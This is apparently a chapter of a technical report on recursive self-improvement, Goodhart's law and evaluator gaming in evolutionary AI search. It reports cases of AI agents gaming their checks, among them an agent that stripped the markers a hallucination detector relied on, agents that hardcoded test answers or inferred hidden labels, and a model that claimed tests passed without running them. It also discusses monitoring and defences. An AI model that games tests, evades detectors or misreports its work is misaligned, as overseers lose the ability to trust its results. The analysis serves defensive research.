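Suppose an agent's first rewrite of its code raises its score by g points, and each later rewrite gains r times as much as the one before. If r is below 1, the total gain can never exceed g/(1 − r). With a first gain of 10 points and r = 0.7, the gains are 10, 7, 4.9 and so on, and their total never exceeds about 33 points. If r is exactly 1, every rewrite adds 10 points and the total rises without limit. Growth accelerates only if r stays above 1.

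| r | Total after 5 rounds | Total after 20 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0.9 | 41.0 | 87.8 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | none |
| 1.2 | 74.4 | 1,867 | none |

The outcome is hard to predict from the early rounds. After five rounds, the totals for r = 0.9 and r = 1 differ by only nine points, which noisy tests could hide, even though only the total for r = 0.9 has a limit. An r below 1 is not necessarily reassuring either, since r = 0.99 allows a total gain of 1,000 points, which may be far more than the operators can handle.

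A better agent finds improvements more easily, which raises r, but the easiest improvements go first, which lowers it. SICA's developers hoped that gains in coding ability would compound in later rounds, which is possible only to the extent that the first effect offsets the second. In practice r will also change from round to round, and the model does not account for how long a round takes.

### What the experiments imply about r

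No experiment described here measured r directly, but several provide indirect evidence. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, gains tapered off quickly when the original agent made all the changes and lasted longer when the agents edited themselves. Self-modification therefore seems to raise r, though this doesn't show that r reaches 1. The weak correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' success is evidence for a lower r, because much of a search's gain in score doesn't make its agents better at improving.

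imp@50 comes closest to what the model needs, since it measures the improver separately from the thing it improves. Estimating r would require the measure for several successive generations of improvers, each working on the best agent the one before had produced. The *Hyperagents* experiment compared evolved improvers with the original one, from a starting score of zero, so it gives no ratio between successive gains. In the longer test, where compounding should have shown up, the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

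Frozen weights limit how long an agent can keep improving itself. Better tools and prompts help it use what its language model can do, but the gains must shrink towards zero as the scaffold approaches the best that the model allows. So r can't stay at 1 or above indefinitely while the model stays the same. Zhang and colleagues accept that the underlying model limits the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its evolved agent reached 59.5 per cent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a stronger model that people had supplied.

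The limit set by a frozen model may not last. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) describes models that edit their own weights, in one case to repair a damaged copy. Ren and colleagues note that updating a model is generally slower than changing its scaffold, and that scaffold changes are easier to reverse. A system that rewrote both could exceed that limit, but its operators would find it harder to undo a bad change.

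Smaller gains also take more testing to detect. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, chance typically moves the score by about 7 percentage points on 50 tasks and 3.5 points on 200, so detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many tasks. If r is 0.7, the gain halves about every two rounds, and the number of tasks needed to check it roughly doubles every round. A search that can't run that many tests will start keeping agents that scored well by luck instead of better ones. Methods such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's reduce the testing needed, but so far people, not the agents, have designed them.

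Benchmarks also distort the estimate because a score can't exceed 100 per cent. Suppose an agent halves its failures every round, going from 50 per cent solved to 75 and then 87.5. Its gains are 25 points and then 12.5, so r = 0.5, even though it removed the same share of its remaining failures each round. A falling r on a nearly solved benchmark may therefore be due more to the limit on scores than to the agent.

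A saturated benchmark can also slow the agent's actual progress. *The Red Queen hypothesis* (Shen, Burkhardt and colleagues, University of Cambridge, 2026) explains that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish, because the scores no longer show which changes help. In *who evaluates the evaluator* (2026), the same team writes that self-improving systems tend to plateau at a level that depends on how good the system is and how well its improvement is measured. They have developed a method meant to get past this plateau. If it works, it will remove one of the current limits on r.

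Errors in the tests can instead make the estimate of r too high, because false gains are counted as real. Both the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² produced false gains by gaming their evaluators. Sakana AI, which helped develop the Darwin Gödel Machine and has since set up a laboratory for recursive self-improvement, reports seeing self-modifications that pass benchmarks but fail in deployment.

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They find that some systems have improved the way they produce later updates, in limited settings, but that studies don't yet establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. This is consistent with self-modification being able to raise r, though nobody has shown that r stays at or above 1. The findings don't rule out r reaching 1 or more, particularly with better models and tests that keep getting harder.

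There is more striking evidence about whole laboratories. In November 2026, the evaluation organisation METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. As Salvaggio reports, METR attributed about 80 per cent of this acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. An AI company can train new models, buy more computers and have people choose what to work on next, whereas the agents described here mostly rewrite code around a frozen model. The estimate suggests that AI is speeding up AI research, but it isn't evidence about evolutionary search and can't be used to set r for an archive of self-modifying agents.

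## Why strong selection on an imperfect score fails

A self-modifying agent, like any search that selects on performance, keeps the changes that raise its score, whether or not they make it better at the work. This does little harm when selection is weak, since even a crude score can separate a robot that walks from one that falls over. As selection gets stronger, more of the winners are candidates that the evaluator overrates. In this section, a candidate's value is what the designers want from it, and its error is its score minus its value.

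### Goodhart's law and its four variants

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply: a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

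In the regressional variant, the score contains noise, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. For example, a mediocre robot can hold a cell of a MAP-Elites grid after one lucky trial.

In the extremal variant, the score tracks value among ordinary candidates but not among the unusual ones that strong selection favours. The image classifier that Nguyen and colleagues fooled was trained on real photographs. Their search produced images unlike any photograph, and for those images the classifier's confidence was no longer evidence that the object it named was present.

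The causal variant occurs when someone intervenes to raise the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Suppose the score counts comments, and careful programmers tend to write more of them. Picking the most heavily commented programs from an existing collection will then find some good ones. But if a language model adds comments to a program, the score rises and the code works no better. A model given the scoring rule can do this in one edit, whereas random mutation can only find it by chance.

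In the adversarial variant, another agent with its own goals undermines the measure. In an open-ended search, that agent may be one of the candidates, such as a coding agent that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well only then.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) considers the regressional variant the easiest to beat, because ordinary statistics can correct for expected noise. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. It is often unclear in practice which variant is at work, and *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, warns that a symptom such as a high score with poor performance does not identify it. For example, calling a failure adversarial requires evidence that an agent worked against the measure.

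### When the error is ordinary noise

The regressional variant is simple to calculate. Suppose a candidate's score is its value plus an error, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Variances add, so the score has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2 ≈ 1.41. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best score among ten candidates averages 1.54 × 1.41 ≈ 2.2.

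To find how much of that is value, let Var(V) be the variance of the value and Var(E) that of the error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for errors and values that average zero becomes

expected value = score × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E)).

Both variances are 1 here, so half of any score is value and half is error.

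| Candidates | Best score | Its expected value | Its expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 raises the winner's score by 2.4 points but its true quality by only 1.2. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. The chosen candidate is worse than its score suggests but still better than one chosen from a smaller pool, so this kind of noise makes strong selection wasteful but not harmful.

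Testing each of 1,000 candidates four times and averaging the results cuts the error's variance to a quarter, which raises the winner's expected value from 2.3 to 2.9. Using the same 4,000 tests to test 4,000 candidates once each raises it only to about 2.6.

Retesting can't remove errors that recur in every test. In an example from Lehman, a lender scores a loan model on accuracy, which ignores that some mistakes do more damage than others.

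### When a few errors are enormous

The result changes if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x². On average, one candidate in 100 then has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Value still follows the standard normal distribution, so a value of 10 practically never occurs.

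| Score | Expected value with normal error | Expected value with heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.15 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.015 |

A candidate of average value (0) needs an error of 200 to score 200, while a candidate with a value of 2 needs an error of 198. An error near 198 is only about 3 per cent more likely than one near 200, so the better candidate has almost no advantage. We can therefore infer from a score of 200 that the error was huge, but we learn almost nothing about the candidate's value.

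Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If value and error are independent, and the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the value's, then as the selection threshold rises, the average value of candidates above it returns to the population average, which is what picking at random would give. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that when the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the value's, score and value are negatively correlated among the top scorers.

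Developers who train a language model on a score often penalise it for departing from its original behaviour, but this safeguard also fails when scores are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that the model can then reach an arbitrarily high average score while hardly departing from that behaviour, by very occasionally producing an enormously overrated output.

The team tested whether real scores behave like this using two reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people prefer. On 16,000 texts written by another language model, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. On 30,000 strings of random words and word fragments, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, while the larger model's were ambiguous. This is mild evidence against heavy tails in such reward models, though the tests measured the tail of the score, not of the error.

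Evaluators in evolutionary search differ in whether their scores have an upper limit. The share of tests a program passes can't exceed 100 per cent, so the distribution of scores can't have a heavy tail. A speed-up has no such limit, and a program that tricks the timer into recording almost no time will appear thousands of times faster. Capping the score helps, but Kwa and colleagues point out that caps can distort the goal. A trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the caps.

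### The Price equation

In the 1970s George Price, who worked mainly on evolutionary genetics, published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in this form:

change in average z = Cov(f/f̄, z) + average of (z′ − z).

Here z is a parent's trait, z′ is the average trait of its offspring, f is how many offspring it has, and f̄ is the average of f across the population. The covariance, Cov, measures the effect of selection and is positive if parents with more of the trait tend to have more offspring. The last term measures how offspring differ from their parents because of mutation or editing, counting each parent once per offspring.

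Suppose three programs have values of 1, 2 and 3, so the average is 2, and their offspring are exact copies. If they have 0, 1 and 2 offspring respectively, the new values are 2, 3 and 3, and the average rises to 2.67. If they have 2, 1 and 0, the average falls to 1.33. If the middle program has all three offspring, selection is as strong as it can be, but the average stays at 2 because the covariance between value and number of offspring is zero.

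If the trait z is the number of offspring, the covariance becomes a variance, which is never negative. So if offspring are exact copies and programs reproduce in proportion to their scores, the average score rises as long as scores differ. But selection raises value only while value and reproductive success have a positive covariance, and an operator who sees only the scores cannot tell when that covariance reaches zero or turns negative.

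Value may still change through the last term. A capable language model might improve programs even if parents were chosen at random, and a poor one might damage them faster than selection can compensate. *Hybrid Evolutionary Computation for Continuous Optimization* (2013) uses the equation to separate these two contributions to an algorithm's progress. However, *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012) notes that the equation, in its most abstract form, lacks the information needed to follow several rounds of selection. A positive covariance in one generation therefore does not guarantee a positive covariance in the next.

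### How a search breeds its own errors

Picking the best of 1,000 candidates selects only once. In evolution, as Manheim and Garrabrant observe, the selected candidates also determine which ones are likely to appear next. Errors that pass from parent to offspring can therefore build up.

Suppose a search produces ten offspring of the current winner in each generation. Each offspring's value differs from its parent's by a random amount from the standard normal distribution. In one version of the search, the error is luck, drawn afresh at every test. In the other, the error comes from an exploit in the program's code, which offspring inherit and which also varies by a standard normal amount. After ten generations from an ancestor that starts at zero, the expected results are:

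| Source of error | Winner's score | Winner's value | Winner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | 12.0 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Inherited exploit | 21.8 | 10.9 | 10.9 |

Luck inflates only the latest score, because the next generation doesn't inherit it. The exploit, like value, grows by about 1.1 points per generation. This can happen without the search or any of the programs aiming to fool the evaluator, because the selection rule treats a point of error the same as a point of value.

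In practice, value is likely to fall behind. The search finds the easiest real improvements first, so offspring differ less and less in value as it nears the limit of what is possible. If the spread of their values halves while the spread of exploits stays the same, value's share of each gain in score drops from a half to a fifth. If the spread of values halves again, the share drops to one seventeenth, though the score may keep rising steadily.

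Harris studies a population of AI systems that design their own successors while people decide which ones get computing power. If deceiving the evaluators gets an AI more computing power than its real ability alone would, the population evolves towards both ability and deception. The result assumes that reproductive success has an upper limit and that every AI has at least some fixed chance of founding a line of successors like itself. The model leaves out AIs that adapt their designs to how people behave. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead of human judgement. This would remove the human judge, but a flawed scoring program can still reward the wrong thing.

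### Overoptimisation curves

To compare how strongly different searches select, researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected candidates has moved from the original one. Its unit is the nat. For picking the best of n samples, the usual formula is

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. This gives 1.4 nats for n = 10, about 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, so each further nat takes almost three times as many samples.

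*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound. If a model can give only five answers, all equally likely, selection cannot move its output distribution more than log 5 ≈ 1.6 nats from the original, however many samples the model draws.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used this measure to study what happens as selection gets stronger. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. It compared pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

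The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n sampling, with d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd).

α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it is lost. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which is 4 nats or about 150 samples. It returns to its starting level at 16 nats, or about 24 million samples. The team chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

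Reinforcement learning, which trains the model on the score instead of picking among its answers, produced a similar rise and fall. It used far more divergence to do so, which means divergence is not a fair way to compare methods. Larger proxies and more training comparisons led to better gold scores. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to the extremal variant. They infer this partly from the shape of the curve, since independent normal noise would have slowed the rise without reversing it.

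*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later reported the same pattern for training methods that use no separate reward model, with GPT-4 judging the answers. Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, true reward under best-of-n sampling changes direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise.

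They also studied softer selection, which picks a candidate with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), much as LoongFlow picks parents. The true reward peaks at the λ where its covariance with the proxy score reaches zero, the same condition as in the Price equation. In one experiment, the proxy was wrong only about the top 5 per cent of 60,000 answers. Even so, with about 50 or more samples, softer selection with a well-chosen λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than always picking the top-scoring answer.

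The newest test asks how much selection a given amount of evidence can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further selection brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. The logarithm arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of many normally distributed answers improves very slowly as their number grows.

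The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and up to 8,192 samples per question. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gain, although plain log M did almost as well at 99.0 per cent. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. If evolutionary evaluators behave similarly, safely making a search much stronger would require a far better-tested evaluator. None of these experiments bred new candidates from the winners, so they do not measure how exploits build up over generations.

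### When more selection does no harm

An imperfect score does not always cause a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which the evaluator adds the same constant to every score. This makes every score wrong but leaves the ranking unchanged, so selection picks the same candidates as it would with a perfect score. The size of the error matters less than which candidates benefit from it.

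Independent errors with light tails are also fairly safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that if value has no upper limit and large errors are rare enough, the expected value of the selected candidates grows without limit as the selection threshold rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, show that value and error don't always have to be independent. If value and error are jointly normal and value varies more than error, value keeps rising with the threshold, even if the two are related. But the correlation between score and value shrinks towards zero among candidates above the threshold. They call this benign. An operator who finds no correlation among the top few candidates therefore can't conclude that selection has stopped working.

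If the condition on the variances fails, selection can do harm from the start, even without heavy tails. Suppose value has a variance of 1, error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, so that worse candidates tend to have larger errors. Each extra point of score then comes with a quarter of a point less value on average.

Kwa and colleagues think that a link between error and value also explains the decline Gao's team saw, even though reward models appear to have light tails. In one of their examples, only mediocre candidates have noisy scores, while very good and very bad candidates are scored accurately. The scores are right on average, yet the highest ones go to mediocre candidates with large errors. Something similar may be common in evolved code. When a scorer accepts a program that skips most of the work, as three of the five scorers that Oved and colleagues examined did,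 the program's error is large because its value is low.

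## How evolving systems have gamed their evaluators, and which defences worked

Developers usually discover an exploit when a score looks too good to be true, and then repair the evaluator. Researchers have collected dozens of such cases, often with the repair that ended the exploit. More recently, they have measured how often searches and coding agents exploit their evaluators, and have tested some defences.

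### Exploits and their repairs

GenProg, an evolutionary system for repairing faulty software, scores each candidate program by how many tests it passes. As *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts, researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg evolved a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, programs scored well if their output matched certain target files. After several generations, one program deleted those files. With nothing left to compare, the scoring function gave every program a perfect score, including many that were visibly broken. Each time, the researchers changed the scoring or prohibited the behaviour, and the search eventually produced working repairs.

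Patching is harder when candidates can behave differently during a test. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from evolving to copy faster. After every mutation, the system measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and removed any mutant that copied faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

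Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as in the normal environment. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the speed-enhancing tasks only part of the time, so some still passed the test and then copied faster. Ofria solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage and removing any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 newer accounts from across machine learning. One concerns Rainbow Teaming, which uses MAP-Elites to find varied prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can learn its weaknesses. Each prompt's score was a second model's estimate of the probability that the answer was unsafe. The search found prompts that misled the target model, but it also filled the archive with failed attacks, strange prompts that misled the scoring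 model into classing safe answers as unsafe.

The developers replaced the score with a judge that compares candidates, and one of them reports that the judge resisted this kind of exploit better. A likely reason is that the search no longer had an absolute score to push upwards. But a candidate still benefits from any flaw that makes the judge prefer it to its rival, and the account gives no exploit rates from before or after the change. The account is good evidence that the original score failed, but weaker evidence that the judge worked better.

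### The hallucination experiment

In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve a fix for a fault in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the language model behind its agents. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a tool call and a result without calling the tool. In one log, it wrote that six software tests had passed when it had not run any.

To detect this, the researchers had each agent's code add markers to the record of every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn up to one point for a log without hallucinations and, once it had achieved that, up to one more if the model used tools every time the agent called it. The agent's score was its average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0.

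Over 150 iterations, one lineage produced an agent that scored 1.67, the average of 2, 2 and 1. Its ancestors had first improved the logging of tool calls and then tried several remedies, such as deleting a reported result when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues judged the agent's solution partial but honest.

Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits in its lineage. The second edit changed the format in which the agent recorded its tool calls and removed the markers the detector looked for, although the instructions had said not to change the markers. The model could still invent results, but the detector could no longer catch them. The agent therefore got the highest score in the run without solving the problem, and that score made it more likely to be chosen as a parent than an honest agent with as many children.

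The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents during self-modification because they had found that exploits were more frequent when the agents could see it, though they give no rates. Hiding the code did not prevent the perfect score, because the detector relied on markers that the agents could edit. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, an agent could not have removed the evidence by changing its own code.

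### Measured rates

Anecdotes can't show how common exploits are, since people tend to collect the striking ones. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, analysed thousands of runs with three frontier models and five agent configurations. Agents repeatedly rewrote programs and saw their results on public tests, but not on a separate set of hidden tests. Some agents sped up kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors, while others improved algorithms for optimisation problems. *SpecBench* (2026) reprints the study as an earlier version of its own work.

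*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) also tested AIDE², the system that rewrites its own research agent, on kernels, a kind of task it had not evolved on. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build another agent that could solve problems in fields such as mathematics, science or programming. It covered 39 combinations of model and field, with three runs of each.

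*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) studied ordinary coding agents, not an evolving population. The agents attempted 154 hard programming problems and could read and edit most of the tests. Nine of the problems were ambiguous, meaning that their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the instructions.

| Study | How it judged exploitation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | score rose on public tests but not on hidden ones | 73.8% on kernels, 46.8% on optimisation problems |
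| *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* | visible score compared with held-out result | 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the evolved one |
| Lu and colleagues | an auditing agent read the code and logs | 5 of 117 runs |
| Gabor and colleagues, 145 clear problems | automatic flags, confirmed by a person | 0.7% to 2.1%, depending on the agent |
| Gabor and colleagues, 9 ambiguous problems | the same | 22% to 44% |

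Much of this spread comes from the definitions. The workshop study counts every public gain without a hidden gain as reward hacking, so it does not distinguish overfitting to the public tests from cheating. In *EvilGenie*, nine submissions on the clear problems passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one, and four of the nine were legitimate attempts. The 73.8 per cent figure is therefore a good measure of how much apparent progress was false, but it probably overstates how often agents exploited the tests.

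The same study's comparison over time is more informative because the definition stays fixed. The rate rose from 26.4 per cent after 10 steps of optimisation to 57.8 per cent after 100. The earlier theory of proxies predicts this rise if real improvements run out before false ones.

The researchers had agents stop and criticise their own work, either at random or after a large jump in the public score. On kernel tasks, this reduced the rate of gaming by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases. On the optimisation problems, it did not consistently reduce the rate, and in some settings the rate rose. Self-criticism is therefore an unreliable defence, perhaps because the same model writes the exploit and judges it.

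### When honest success is out of reach

Agents exploited tests much more often when they had little chance of succeeding honestly. On the nine ambiguous problems in *EvilGenie*, OpenAI's Codex wrote test answers directly into its program in four cases, Anthropic's Claude Code in three and Google's Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems are too few to estimate exact rates, but the difference from the clear problems is large. Correcting faulty tests is therefore one defence against this kind of exploitation.

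Lu and colleagues used this tendency to test their auditing agent. When they asked models to attack the evaluation, the models almost always refused. The researchers then gave agents the ordinary task but withheld the credentials that the agents being built needed to call a language model. Seven of eight runs broke the rules, although none of the instructions asked for an exploit. A model's refusal of an explicit request to cheat is therefore weak evidence that it won't cheat under pressure.

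An evolutionary search can create the same pressure even when nobody withholds anything, because few legitimate edits can still raise a score that is already close to the highest possible.

A more capable model can also find exploits that earlier systems missed. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that had to reach a particular character deep in the dungeon in the game NetHack. It achieved a record success rate of 40 per cent by making its own character hallucinate, so that a nearby monster sometimes looked like the target. The reward function counted this as success. Earlier methods tested on the task had not found this exploit.

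In *EvilGenie*, by contrast, Anthropic's more capable reasoning models exploited the tests less. Gabor and colleagues warn that these models may have had less need to cheat because the benchmark stayed the same, and that they might still cheat on harder problems. Developers can't assume that stronger models will cheat more or less, and need to retest an evaluator whenever they put a stronger model into the search.

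### Selecting on scores the agent cannot see

In AIDE², an agent solving a task sees a public score and tries to raise it, but the outer search selects agents on a private score. An agent that inflates its public score without improving its work gains nothing in selection, and may do worse because it has wasted effort.

In earlier results reported by Noqta, the exploit rate on kernels fell from 63 per cent for the starting agent to 34 per cent for the evolved one, compared with 42 per cent for an agent tuned by experts. The newer paper shows a similar pattern on 38 held-out cases. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the starting agent to 39 per cent for an intermediate agent and 32 per cent for the final one, compared with 39 per cent for the expert-tuned agent.

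These percentages correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is unlikely to be luck alone, but the evolved agent beat the expert-tuned one by only three cases. The selection score had never measured exploits on kernels, so this is encouraging evidence that a defence can carry over to a new kind of task.

According to Noqta, the evolved agent's defences included instructions against overfitting, fixed checks on outputs and the removal of statistical outliers. AIDE² also repaired a bug in its own evaluation code rather than exploiting it. However, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* cautions that its results do not show which rewrites reduced the exploits. The results also come from a single lineage of agents, so the effect of the private score can't be separated from everything else that changed. The final agent still exploited the evaluator in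 nearly a third of cases.

The search selects agents using the private score, so that score is not strictly a held-out test. If the search tries enough agents, some will do well on the private score by luck or through a flaw that both scores share. The kernel tasks provide stronger evidence because the search did not use them for selection.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the most instructive failure of hidden labels. In this Anthropic experiment, nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong language model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and code, and repeatedly built on whatever had scored well. The setting therefore has much in common with an evolutionary search, although no program bred the agents from an archive.

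The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered. Zero meant no improvement over the weak model, and 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. For example, if the weak model scored 60 per cent and the strong model could reach 80 per cent with correct answers, a method that brought the strong model to 75 per cent would score 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23 on the task of judging which chat answers people prefer. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

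The researchers had tried hard to prevent exploits. They removed the labels from the agents' working environment and kept the evaluator on a remote server. They also balanced the coding data so that difficulty alone would not reveal the right answer. The agents still exploited the setup in four ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

- They found patterns in the data that gave away answers without any help from the weak model.
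- They trained the same method with many random starting settings and kept the luckiest result, in an extreme case using it to train the next generation.
- They worked out some hidden labels from how the score changed when they changed their answers.
- On coding problems, they ran the programs to see which ones were correct, which bypassed both models.

The agents could submit as often as they liked, which gave them many chances to keep the luckiest result. This is an example of the winner's curse, because it raises the score without improving the method.

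Each returned score reveals a little about the hidden answers, so one defence is to limit submissions. A cap suppressed the exploits only when it allowed no more than about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions more carefully and used the same exploits. A cap of about ten would also remove most of the feedback that a search needs.

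Wen and colleagues also tested methods on data that differed from the training data, a common way to expose shortcuts. In mathematics and coding, methods that exploited patterns in the training data also passed these tests, presumably because the test data contained the same patterns. The researchers therefore recommend testing discoveries on entirely new datasets.

When they did this with two methods found on the chat task, both worked on mathematics but only one worked on coding. Using one of the best methods in Anthropic's own training of a much larger model improved results by half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they had not drawn the necessary information out of the larger model, so this doesn't prove that the method was an exploit. They don't report a rate of exploitation, and it is unclear how much of the 0.97 would remain on a completely fresh test.

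### How one inflated score spreads

Programs can pass exploits on to their offspring, so a single program with an exploit can become the ancestor of almost every later program. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) studies this risk in Vesper, a system in which coding agents evolve programs.

Vesper divides its population into five islands of up to five programs each. It chooses a parent from the top fifth by score 70 per cent of the time and from the rest 30 per cent of the time. Suppose that a program on a full island finds an exploit and gets the highest score, that its offspring inherit the exploit, and that each new program replaces the lowest-scoring one. The program that found the exploit is then the only one in the island's top fifth, so Vesper chooses it as the parent 70 per cent of the time.

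| Programs with the exploit | Chance that the next offspring has it |
|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 70% |
| 2 of 5 | 77.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 85% |
| 4 of 5 | 92.5% |

On these assumptions, the exploit fills the island after about five new programs on average. Choosing parents completely at random would only raise this to about ten, because survival would still depend on the score. After every 50 programs, Vesper also copies the best programs to the neighbouring islands. The five islands form a ring, so an exploit could reach all of them in two rounds of copying.

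The size of the false score matters less when a search selects by rank, as Vesper does. A program with an impossible score of ten billion then gets no more offspring than it would with a score just above the best legitimate one. If the chance of breeding were proportional to the score, that program would immediately produce almost all the offspring. Capping scores would reduce this advantage, but the program would still rank first.

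An exploit can also benefit programs that don't inherit it. When one GenProg candidate deleted the target files, every candidate got a perfect score, so selection could no longer distinguish good programs from bad ones. Removing that program and its descendants would not have repaired the search, because the researchers also had to restore the files and retest the remaining programs.

### Screening candidates before they breed

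Vesper's defence is to have a second agent read each program's code after the evaluator has scored it. The agent decides whether the program solves the problem or exploits the scoring, and Vesper excludes any program the agent flags from the pool of parents.

Ishibashi and colleagues tested this on packing 26 circles into a square, with two runs per condition and a budget of 40 million tokens per run. All runs with screening used gpt-5.1-codex-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, as the screener.

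| Model writing the programs | Access to records of past attempts | Share flagged | Best valid score with screening | Best valid score without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.2-codex | no | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.2-codex | yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | no | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |
| gpt-5.1-codex-mini | yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |

Without screening, the stronger model's programs recorded scores above ten billion, although the best known packings score about 2.636. With screening, the highest recorded score was always plausible. The screener seems to have caught every gross exploit that would otherwise have ranked first, even though it was a weaker model than the one writing the programs. This is good evidence that screening can keep such programs from being used as parents for new ones.

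The evidence that screening leads to better results is much weaker. Ishibashi and colleagues write that it improved the stronger model's performance, but the best valid scores do not support this. After the unscreened runs, the researchers discarded every score above 3, and the best remaining scores were as good as the screened ones or better. The exploits had therefore not stopped the search from finding an excellent packing. They might do more harm on a harder problem, where progress needs a long chain of valid improvements.

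Screening also uses up part of the budget. With gpt-5.2-codex, the screened runs produced about a quarter fewer programs than the unscreened ones. With the cheaper model, screening used budget but flagged nothing. There were probably no exploits to find, since that model's unscreened scores also stayed within the possible range.

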